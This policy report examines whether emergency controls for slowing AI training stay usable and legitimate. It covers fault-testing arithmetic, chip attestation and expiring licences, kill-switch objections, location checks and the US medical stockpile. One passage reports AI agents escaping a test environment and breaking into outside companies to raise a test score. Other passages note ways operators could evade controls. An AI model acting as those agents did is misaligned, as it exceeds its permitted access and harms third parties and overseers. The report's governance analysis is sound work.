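# Whether standby emergency controls over AI infrastructure stay usable and legitimate

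## What standby controls are and how they go wrong

A standby emergency control is a legal power or technical function that somebody keeps ready for use only in a crisis. Examples include national stockpiles of medical supplies, backup cooling systems in nuclear reactors, rules that let a stock exchange halt trading, and statutes that give a president extra economic powers during a declared emergency. Societies keep these controls ready because a crisis leaves little time to build them. But they sit unused most of the time, so nobody learns from daily experience whether they still work or whether the public would still tolerate them.

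In 2026, AI companies, their employees and the US government began to argue seriously about standby controls for AI, which would slow or stop the training or use of AI systems if necessary. These controls have almost no track record, so the best available evidence of how a new one might perform is the long and partly bad record of older standby controls.

In this report, activation means using a standby control outside a test. The trigger is the condition that must hold before anyone may activate the control, and the expiry is the date a power or order lapses unless someone renews it.

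### Authority and capability

A standby control needs both authority, the legal right to order an emergency action, and capability, the technical or physical means of carrying the order out. The two often come from different people.

The legal authority to use an emergency control and the technical capability to carry it out can exist separately. A minister may have a statutory power to halt a dangerous training run but no way of finding out which data centre is running it. A chip maker may be able to disable its products remotely even though no law settles who may ask it to, or on what grounds. Companies can also create technical capability almost by accident. A company that sells attestation (a chip's signed statement of what software it is running) or licences that chips must renew has built part of an emergency control, even if its customers bought the product for another reason.

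Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, separates legal authority from technical capability in its advice on preparing for an AI crisis. It wants governments to draft contingency powers in advance, including powers to demand data quickly and to restrict operations temporarily. It wants developers to build in "kill switches" that shut a system down or pause it, but concedes that the technical means of intervening in AI systems may not yet exist at scale. Its model for the legal powers is the "dormant" agreement, which negotiators finish early and set aside until it is needed. The United States led the drafting of an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases, years before governments were willing to adopt it, so the text was ready when they agreed in 2016. The case is encouraging, but most of what follows concerns controls that, unlike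 a treaty text, deteriorate while they sit unused.

### Decay, mission creep and failure on demand

A control decays when it loses the ability to work while lying unused. Batteries run down and seals perish. Software interfaces change, so a function that nobody has called for years may no longer work. Legal powers also decay, in a looser sense, when the officials who knew the procedure retire or the industry named in the statute has reorganised.

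Mission creep is the use of a control for purposes beyond the one that justified it. It happens because the control works. Once a government or company has paid for a capability, each further use costs little, and somebody usually has a problem it would solve.

Reducing one of these dangers can increase the other. A control that operators use every week will not decay unnoticed, but weekly use breaks the promise to use it only in an emergency. Regular tests are the obvious solution because they exercise the capability without anyone activating it, but their value depends on how much they can reveal.

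Failure on demand means that a control does not work when someone tries to use it. The control may have decayed while idle, or the strain of activation can break it even if it was in good order a moment before. *Use of a Monte Carlo algorithm to establish an improved method*, a Virginia Tech study of standby equipment in nuclear plants, models the two causes separately. It uses a rate of failure per unit of time for faults that develop while a component sits idle, and a probability of failure per demand for faults caused by switching it on. The distinction matters for AI because a command that pauses one test server may behave differently when ten thousand machines receive it at once, and careful upkeep during standby would not reveal this problem.

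### What "usable" and "legitimate" mean here

A control is usable if it works in time, reaches its target and leaves other systems running. How quickly it must work depends on the emergency. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes its most worrying scenario as one in which AI capabilities jump every week or even every day. A control that takes a month to activate would be useless in that scenario. The need to protect other systems is easy to forget. Cutting the power to a data centre stops a training run, but it also shuts down any hospital and bank systems hosted there.

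A control is legitimate if it is lawful, limited, reviewable and accepted by those it binds. A limited control has a defined trigger, a defined scope and an expiry. A control is reviewable if a court or another independent body can examine an activation and undo it soon enough for the ruling to matter. Chatham House similarly calls for triggers fixed beforehand, judicial boundaries, scrutiny and strict transparency, so that contingency powers do not become a way to bypass democratic accountability.

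Standby controls also need acceptance, which means that the companies and people under an order generally comply and take their complaints to the proper place instead of evading it. They don't have to agree with the order, since emergency powers exist to bind people who would rather not be bound. With AI, acceptance matters as much for practical reasons as for moral ones, because private companies own most of the machines and, as Chatham House observes, control most of the information about what the systems can do. A government that activates a control over these companies needs their engineers to cooperate.

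Usability and legitimacy also affect each other over time. If the first activation harms thousands of bystanders, the second will meet more resistance, and officials who foresee this may wait too long to use the controls.

### The arithmetic of hidden faults

Reliability engineers use a simple model of decay to work out how much testing a control needs. They apply it to equipment such as the emergency valve that stops a storage tank from overfilling. The valve can seize open, and nobody will know until someone tests it or the tank overflows.

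Suppose that hidden faults strike at random, at a constant average rate λ. Suppose too that a technician tests the device at regular intervals of length T and at once repairs whatever the test finds. The chance that the device still works at a time t after a good test is e^(−λt), so the chance that it is broken is 1 − e^(−λt). Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), average this over the whole interval. With faults of this kind, the average unavailability, meaning the share of time for which the device is out of order, comes to:

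1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

When λT is small, this is roughly λT/2. A fault that happens at a random time between two tests falls, on average, halfway through the interval, and the device then stays broken for the other half.

If a device develops one hidden fault every five years on average, its fault rate λ is 0.2 per year. The five-year figure is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Time between tests | Average unavailability | Chance of being broken just before the next test |
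|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| One year | 9% | 18% |
| Five years | 37% | 63% |
| Ten years | 57% | 86% |

The bottom row shows the most worrying case, a control of this quality that goes ten years without a test. It very probably no longer works, but from the outside it looks the same as when it was installed.

Engineers call the average figure the probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen and Rausand remark that the name is slightly misleading, because the figure does not depend on how often demands occur. It equals the chance of failure in a real emergency only if the timing of emergencies is unrelated to the state of the device. That assumption fails if a storm causes the emergency and also cuts the control's power supply, or if an adversary waits until the control is down.

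The main remedy is the proof test, which Lundteigen and Rausand's *Testing and Maintenance* defines as a carefully planned periodic test designed to reveal every dangerous hidden fault in a safety system. Most proof tests find nothing. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that, for a good industrial component with two faults per million hours, yearly tests would go on for about 56 years before one found a fault. A budget committee would probably question the need for a test that has found nothing in twenty years.

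Real tests also fall short of the definition. No test that an operator can safely run will find some faults, and Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that these may stay hidden for the whole life of the system, until a real demand or a complete overhaul. If one fault in five is of this sort in the example above, the chance that the device is broken after ten years is about one in three, even with monthly tests. The untestable share could well be larger for a control over AI, because a drill can show that a command reaches a chip but can hardly show that a judge would uphold the order, or that a company would obey it in the week of a product launch.

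Testing more often also adds downtime, since a device is usually out of service while somebody tests or repairs it. Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare include this downtime in the formula, which gives a best interval between tests. Testing more often than that increases average unavailability. If each test in the worked example takes the device out of service for one day, the best interval is about two months, and average unavailability cannot fall below roughly 3%. The figure of under 1% for monthly tests holds only if the tests take almost no time.

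A control also has several links, and it fails if any one of them is broken. In the tank example, a sensor must notice the rising level, a logic unit must decide to act, and a valve must close. When each link is reliable, the unavailability of the whole chain is roughly the sum of the links' unavailabilities. An emergency order similarly needs somebody to detect the danger, somebody with authority to decide, and somebody with the capability to carry out the decision. If each link develops a hidden fault once every five years on average and all of them are tested yearly, the whole chain is out of order about a quarter of the time.

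### Why a second copy may not help

The natural response is to install a spare. With yearly tests, the chance that a single copy is broken averages 9%. If the copies fail independently, the chance that all of them are broken averages about 1% with two copies and about 0.2% with three.

Copies rarely fail independently. Two valves from one factory may have the same bad seal, and two switches may share a power cable. Engineers model this with beta, the fraction of faults that disable every copy at once. Such faults act like a single extra component in series with all the copies, with no spare of its own. In the formula given by NTNU's *Shock model*, a teaching page on hidden faults, one term shrinks quickly as copies are added, but the other, βλT/2, does not include the number of copies.

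If a tenth of faults are shared, two copies in the worked example are both broken about 2% of the time. With three copies, all are broken 1.1% of the time, and adding more leaves the figure at about 1%. If half of the faults are shared, two copies are both broken about 5% of the time, which is about half the figure for one copy. Lundteigen and Rausand analyse a system that needs any two of its three components to work, with a tenth of faults shared, and find that shared faults account for about 87% of the total probability of failure.

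A spare does not make up for a lack of testing. If two fully independent copies of a control go untested for ten years, there is still a 75% chance that both are broken.

These percentages are not forecasts for any AI control. They depend on an assumed fault rate, and legal authority does not fail at a constant random rate as a seal does. The structure applies to AI controls better than the numbers do. If two shutdown functions rely on the same signing key, supplier or disputed statute, the faults that matter most will disable both at once.

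### Why the question is live for AI

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,324 signatories a few days later, according to Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems. Their central complaint, as reprinted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, was that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Technical tools provide the capability to pace development and governance tools largely provide the authority, so the signatories believed that both were missing.

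The workers did not ask anyone to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On this view, no company can credibly slow down alone because it would lose ground to less careful rivals, but a government could check that all of them were slowing at once.

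Recent events, described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, had made the request less abstract. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism and disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code. On 21 July, a week before the statement, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, to score better on a cybersecurity test.

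Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. But only a small minority of staff signed. A first-day tally that Mowshowitz quotes put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff.

They also disagreed with one another, and their disagreements reflect the dangers described above. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collected some of their personal comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI raised the problem of mission creep, hoping that the governance tools would not become sprawling or excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. IFP, which is outside the companies,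 called the term "pacing" vague and warned against setting up a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse. It suggested a policy in the form of a standby control, which would define in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous, set thresholds, and shift computing power and staff to other work only if a company crosses one.

The heads of the companies later went further than the statement. On 12 September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were calling for an actual slowdown. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), competition, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump all stood in the way.

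What should trigger a standby control is also unsettled. Pachocki proposed that companies set common limits partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures on 4 December, but cautioned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a limit based on loss alone could miss a good part of what makes a model dangerous.

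Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, wrote in November that nobody yet knew how pacing would work, but he expected governments to attempt it anyway. He argued that without a prepared mechanism they would use a blunt one, such as shutting down one or two laboratories or banning new models. The US government had already acted abruptly in June, when an order under export-control law took two of Anthropic's models offline for several weeks.

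## Provenance tools and the slowdown features they could carry

A government that wanted to slow AI without closing a company would need a way to control the machines themselves. Building one from nothing would take years, but companies already install provenance tools, which record where a chip, computation, model or picture came from and let others check the record. Some of these tools rely on a secret key inside each chip and a server that checks it, which together provide much of what such a control would need. They would still need a slowdown feature, a function that could, on instruction, limit the speed or scale of AI training or use.

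### Four kinds of provenance tool

Tools for chip identity and location prove that a chip is genuine and show roughly where it is. They are mainly used for export control. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and officials want to know whether a chip sold to a Malaysian company is still in Malaysia. These tools could also carry a slowdown feature, because they already communicate with the hardware that does the training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 hardware mechanisms, describes one version, region locking, which disables a chip if nobody can verify its location.

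A certificate for a computation is a statement, signed by the chip, about the software it loaded. In more ambitious proposals, the statement also covers how many operations the chip performed or which data it used. These certificates are the best candidates for carrying a slowdown feature, because a chip that can prove what it is running can also check whether it has permission to run it.

Developers can also sign a finished model's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single number in the model file. Users can then check that nobody has tampered with their copy. Inspectors can use training records to check how the model was produced. In a method called proof-of-learning, the developer saves snapshots of the model during training along with a list of the data used, and an inspector reruns a few segments of the training to see whether the results match.

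A signature could support a limit on use, because a data centre could refuse to load any model without a valid one. It could not slow the training of a new model, which has no signature yet. Training records could slow it only if somebody made further computing time depend on them, for example by releasing next month's allowance after inspecting this month's snapshots. Neither tool does much about models whose weights are already public, because nobody can recall the copies and, as Ansari points out, users can strip or forge the provenance data.

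Content credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. The standard attaches a signed manifest to an image, video or sound file. The manifest records the camera or program that made the file and any later edits. It also includes a hash of the content, so software can warn a viewer if the file has changed since signing. Watermarks are patterns hidden in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words. A detector can often find them even after the manifest has been removed.

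Neither content credentials nor watermarks can slow a training run. A label on an image describes finished work, and the chips that train models work without it. Revoking a certificate, as Nikon did for some of its cameras in 2025, makes the labels untrustworthy, but the cameras can still take pictures. A regulator could in principle forbid an image service to publish unsigned output and then let the service's signing certificate lapse. That would restrict one commercial service, but anyone running their own copy of the model could delete the signing step.

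### Attestation, step by step

Cloud customers use attestation, a chip's signed statement of what it is running, to check a rented machine before they send it confidential data. On a chip such as Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor launched in 2022, it works roughly as follows:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
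2. When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, the low-level software that runs the device. Engineers call this secure boot.
3. The chip measures what it has loaded, by computing hashes of the firmware and its settings.
4. A verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number together with the measurements, so nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one.
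5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with a list of approved versions.
6. Somebody decides what to do about the result.

The first five steps only produce information. The decision in the sixth may be to make a log entry, raise an alarm or withhold something the machine needs. Cloud customers already do the last of these on a small scale by encrypting their data and having a key server release the decryption key only to machines that pass the check. If the encrypted file is a model, a machine that fails the check cannot load it. This is a kind of brake, but the model's owner controls it and uses it to prevent theft. A government would need the owner's cooperation to use it for anything else.

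Attestation has limits even as a source of information. It identifies software better than the software's purpose, since the same program can train a weather model or a model that writes malware. Frontier training runs also use hundreds or thousands of chips at once, but according to Ansari, attestation on the H100 did not cover jobs spread over several chips. Nvidia planned to add this in a later generation.

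The scheme also depends on each chip's key staying secret. An attacker who extracts the key can sign whatever statement the verifier expects. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, an Intel system for isolating sensitive software, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt.

### From a signed statement to a brake

The simplest addition is a licence that expires. The chip runs normally while it holds a valid signed licence, and slows or stops when the licence runs out. The authority activates the brake by not renewing the licence. This is harder to evade than a stop command, because an operator can block a command by unplugging a network cable, but the licence on a disconnected chip would still expire.

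A chip whose license expires could slow down instead of stopping completely. Ansari describes a scheme from the research institute RAND, called offline licensing, in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal performance. A cluster of 100,000 unlicensed chips would do the work of 1,000 licensed ones. Its operators could still save their work and run small jobs, but a frontier training run would effectively end.

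The difficult choice is how long each licence should last, because a chip stops when its licence expires, whether the issuer refused to renew it or the licence server broke down. A sensible operator would renew early so that a broken server did not stop the whole fleet. Suppose that chips renew every day and each licence lasts 30 days. The fleet can then survive an outage of about 29 days, but it can also keep training for about 29 days after a government tells the issuer to stop renewing. If chips renew every hour and each licence lasts a day, training stops within 24 hours of such an order, but an outage of more than a day also stops the fleet. Several independent licence servers would make short licences safer if they did not share the same faults.

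An expiring licence has one large advantage over an ordinary emergency switch. Chips would use the renewal system every hour or every day, so a fault in it would be unlikely to stay hidden for ten years. But even a thousand successful renewals wouldn't show that the chips slow down when a licence lapses. And because every customer would need the licence every day, its issuer would have constant leverage over them, which creates an obvious risk of mission creep.

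A second possible addition is a cap on computation, where the chip counts its operations and stops at a limit. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and power use, which designers could adapt. But those counters were built for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them, so Ansari judges this the weakest design against an adversary.

Counting also has to cover the whole cluster. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a realistic round figure for an H100, 10,000 chips reach that total in about 29 days, after 10^21 operations each. A cap of 10^21 operations per chip would therefore stop a company with 10,000 chips at the threshold, but would let a company with 20,000 chips train a model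 using twice as many operations. To cap a model, the authority must know which chips are working together, and developers can obscure this. One analysis that Ansari cites found that the training of BLOOM, a language model from 2022, could in theory have been hidden as 58 separate runs.

The strictest addition lets the chip, or the software that schedules jobs, start a large training run only if an approver has signed it. Some proposals require signatures from several parties, modeled on the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. Nobody has settled who would hold the keys, who would choose the signatories or what should happen if one of them did not answer.

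The system would also have to recognise training runs. Classifiers based on power use, network traffic and similar signals have identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but researchers have not systematically tested them against operators who try to disguise their training runs.

### What engineers have proposed

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, helped bring the licensing idea into policy debate in 2024 with a report by Onni Aarne and colleagues. In Ansari's summary of this line of proposals, a small extra processor on the chip holds a signed certificate that a regulator renews periodically, and the chip slows down or halts if the certificate lapses. Aarne and colleagues estimated that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms fully, and that the new chips would need another four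 years to spread widely enough. On those estimates, if work began in January 2027, the system would be in place between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

A more detailed design, by a researcher named Petrie, spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a piece of essential circuitry and holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts that circuitry, and the resulting faults make the chip useless. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use around 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that the blocks can stay this small once designers add protection against attackers who read secrets from a chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

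Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, put enforcement in a single "guarantee processor" that sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and inspects the instructions and data that pass in and out. It can count operations, record hashes of the training data and apply rules that its controllers may update. If somebody opens the enclosure, the device wipes its secrets and can blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. Its designers recommend open-source components so that outsiders can check it, and they suggest that operating licences might need approval from a majority of a group of governments. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. Nobody has yet published a measurement of how much the inspection would slow the chip.

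FlexHEGs might not require a new generation of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats them as a kind of network tap, a device outside the chip that intercepts data passing between processors. Engineers could fit some versions to existing machines, though the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chip. Baker and colleagues are wary of verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

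These proposals are at very different stages. Ansari sorts them into four grades. "Currently deployable" means that production systems or functional prototypes exist, and "near-term" means that the remaining work is ordinary engineering. "Requires R&D" means that the idea is plausible but lacks a working prototype. "Speculative" means that there is no clear way to build it. The ratings most relevant to a slowdown are these:

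| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| A cloud company suspends a customer or limits its chips | Currently deployable |
| Software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays | Near-term |
| Attestation built on existing commercial chips | Near-term |
| Attestation that withstands a hostile state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| A counter on the chip that caps its operations | Requires R&D |
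| Hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licences | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
| Approval of each training run by several parties | Speculative |
| Limits on networking built into the chip | Speculative |

Monitoring mechanisms are mostly further developed than mechanisms for restraint. The exception is a cloud provider's power to suspend accounts, which needs no new hardware. Providers use this power routinely, but it doesn't work against a developer that owns its data centre.

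The grades also depend on the expected attacker. Ansari distinguishes commercial firms, which would mostly look for software flaws, from well-resourced criminal groups and from states that can dismantle a chip in a laboratory. Much of the difficulty in the "requires R&D" rows comes from the last two. A domestic slowdown would mainly bind a handful of well-known companies that have a lot to lose from a conviction, so it could probably work with weaker hardware than a treaty with China would need.

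### What is on sale

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the best example of a provenance tool in commercial use. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips' performance across data centres, and it could also indicate which country the chips were in (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). The software is free and was originally optional. It uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

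On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers still run the software to prove the identity and location of their chips, but the records now support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, describes the change as part of a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia announced the change one day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China.

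A monitoring aid became a condition of doing business in less than a year. This is close to mission creep, though Nvidia announced the new purpose and the tool still only reports data. It covered just over 100,000 chips at the end of November.

All the functions Nvidia lists for Fleet Intelligence are for reporting, and the company says its chips contain no kill switch. The tool could slow a customer down only if someone attached a consequence to a bad or missing report. Nvidia could do this by contract, for instance by refusing to sell more chips to a customer that stopped reporting. That would limit the customer's growth but leave its existing machines running. Stopping those machines would require firmware that enforces an expiring licence.

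Chip makers can sell hardware whose abilities depend on a licence. Intel On Demand, for example, let buyers pay to unlock features already built into a processor, and Ansari notes that RAND's researchers cited it as a commercial precedent for offline licensing. But customers who pay to unlock a feature have much less reason to attack the lock than customers whom a regulator is trying to slow down.

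Location checks may be closer to having such a function. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that mature methods can even restrict where a chip is used. Such a restriction controls location rather than speed, but the mechanism would be much the same, since the chip stops working when a check fails. Ansari's rating for off-switches implies that the research literature contained no working prototype by April 2026. The rating is weaker evidence about products, because Ansari surveyed published research and policy proposals, not vendors' catalogues.

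### The case against built-in switches

Nvidia objects to kill switches in principle. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a switch which can disable a chip remotely is a permanent flaw outside the user's control and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares such a switch to a car's parking brake that the dealer can operate by remote control. The same family of processors runs in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so an attacker who captured the switch could disrupt those as well as chatbots. Nvidia also warns that switches would destroy trust in American technology, and cites the Clipper chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access.

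The point about attackers is strong, because a signing key that could halt most of the world's AI chips would be an extremely valuable target, and a licence server would be an attractive one too. Designers could reduce the danger, but not remove it, by limiting the feature to data-centre chips and dividing the key among several holders.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. Nvidia says there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, which is true but does not apply to a licence condition that the seller publishes and the buyer accepts. The company also contrasts hardware switches with optional software that the user controls, but Fleet Intelligence no longer fits that description for neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the question too, since foreign customers may prefer a chip that no American official can turn off.

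China has already raised this worry. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors, but this is hard to prove because a buyer cannot easily inspect billions of transistors for a hidden function. The episode suggests that talk in Washington of switches can damage trust before anyone builds one. It also supports the flexHEG designers' preference for open-source components, which a suspicious government could at least examine.

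Importing countries worry as much about who controls the switch as about whether it is secure. Ansari calls the main objection to remote disablement political, because disablement would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, power over infrastructure that other countries depend on. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, inspects nuclear facilities with the consent of member states and cannot turn them off.

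### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location verification is the provenance function closest to becoming law. The most promising method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known location sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, could not answer a server there in less than 17 milliseconds, however good its connection.

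A smuggler cannot shorten the communication delay, only add to it. The method still fails if the smuggler extracts the chip's secret key and installs it in a device near the server, so its reliability depends on the underlying attestation. Slow networks can also make a correctly located chip look too far away, so the servers must be fairly close to the chips they check. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judged that a software-only version was feasible and relatively cheap. By Ansari's account, the estimate was under $1 million over several years, with several dozen servers. Ansari's "near-term" rating already looks cautious, given that Nvidia now uses communication delays across a fleet of 100,000 chips.

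*Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compared this method with the alternatives. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, explained the findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The researchers examined physical inspections, inspections by mail and by video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning and signal timing. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria.

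They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. Feldgoise still said signal timing has serious limitations and recommended inspections as a supplement. The scale of smuggling is also uncertain. One estimate is that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, more than four times the number that Fleet Intelligence now covers.

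CSET was studying smuggling, and a location check alone does not slow anyone down. In an emergency, authorities can use it to learn which chips are within their reach, and so where to start looking for a training run they want to halt.

The Chip Security Act would make some such check compulsory. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The committee text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. Commerce could choose from several options, which include site inspections, company statements and signal timing. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, makes the good practical objection that the text calls for "periodic" audits, and an operator who knows when the inspector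 is coming can move the evidence first.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia apparently took a different view in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

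Foster has an interest in the bill, and he said Nvidia never put anything in writing. But his account is easy to believe, because less than three weeks later the company required a whole class of foreign customers to use its own tracking software. That requirement doesn't show whether Nvidia could build a secure slowdown feature, which is a much harder task.

By early December, supporters of the Chip Security Act were trying to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, with two other measures on chip exports. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December to attach all three, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. On 8 December, House leaders published a defence bill of more than 4,000 pages that would further restrict China's access to AI chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider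 defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that a vote could come that week. The Chip Security Act was not yet law then.

Even if the bill passes, it will provide less of an emergency control than its name suggests. The committee text requires verifying whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, which can be done without any ability to slow the chip. This requirement applies to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, and Nvidia's new rule applies to cloud companies outside the United States. Neither covers the American data centres where a US government trying to slow its own leading developers would most need a working emergency control.

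## The US medical stockpile in the 2020 pandemic

The Strategic National Stockpile, the US government's reserve of drugs, vaccines and medical equipment, is one of the best documented of the older standby controls. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined it in *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), as did the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023). When officials activated the stockpile against COVID-19 in March 2020, they shipped supplies quickly and ran out almost at once.

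### Purpose and funding

Congress first paid for the stockpile in 1998, to prepare for chemical or biological attacks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, it extended the mission to any public health emergency. States and hospitals were meant to hold their own supplies, and the stockpile would add to them when they ran low. Gregory Burel, who directed the stockpile for almost 13 years, told a Senate committee that in many cases staff could start sending supplies within 4 to 6 hours of a decision and finish within 15 (Burel, 2020, *Testimony of Gregory Burel*).

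The stockpile went on to help with hurricanes, Ebola and Zika. Burel called this "mission gallop" instead of mission creep. The new tasks were lawful and fairly popular, so they did little harm to the stockpile's legitimacy, but they made it less usable because each one needed stock and the budget did not grow to match.

The two auditors differ on how that budget changed. The HHS Office of Inspector General found it roughly flat after 2002 and lower in 2017 than in 2010. GAO found that regular appropriations rose from $522 million in 2013 to $845 million in 2022, and that in most years Congress gave at least what the administration requested. The inspector general's measure can include transfers and emergency money, which may explain part of the difference. But the requests did not reliably reflect need, because while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran the stockpile,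 officials could not ask for more without cutting other CDC programmes. One official told GAO that buying every recommended quantity would cost billions of dollars more each year.

### Where the masks went

In 2006 the government used special influenza funding to buy 104 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out most airborne particles, and 52 million simpler face masks. H1N1 influenza arrived in 2009. The CDC released a quarter of its influenza supplies on 26 April, and a week later every state and local jurisdiction except two Pacific territories had received its share, according to GAO's *Influenza Pandemic* (2011).

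Patel, D'Alessandro and colleagues reported in *Personal Protective Equipment Supply Chain* that the CDC sent out 75% of the stockpile's N95s and 25% of its face masks over the whole pandemic. That is about 78 million N95s and 13 million face masks. The Press Democrat's March 2020 report, *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*, gives 85 million N95s.

Some of these supplies were probably unnecessary. Nebraska officials told GAO they had used only a few cases of what they received, and planners had not arranged to recover the rest.

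The federal government did little to restock the protective equipment. The manufacturers' trade association asked for immediate restocking in 2009, and the association of state health officials repeated the request in 2010. Burel testified that Congress never renewed the dedicated funds. Between 2015 and 2019, HHS made no protective equipment purchase over $1 million for the stockpile. In December 2019, the warehouses held 12.6 million N95s, about an eighth of the number bought in 2006.

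The Press Democrat reported that another 5 million masks had expired. Stockpile officials had kept old masks because they could not afford new ones, and had commissioned a study of whether the old ones still protected the wearer. Officials were also unsure how many masks they had. Robert Kadlec, the senior HHS official for preparedness, told a Senate committee in March 2020 that the stockpile held 35 million N95s, and his department then corrected the figure to about a third of that.

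The stockpile lost some masks to expiry, a form of decay, but most of the loss came from its use in 2009. It worked then, but much less was left for 2020. Software that slows a chip can be used repeatedly without running out, though the public might become less willing to tolerate its use.
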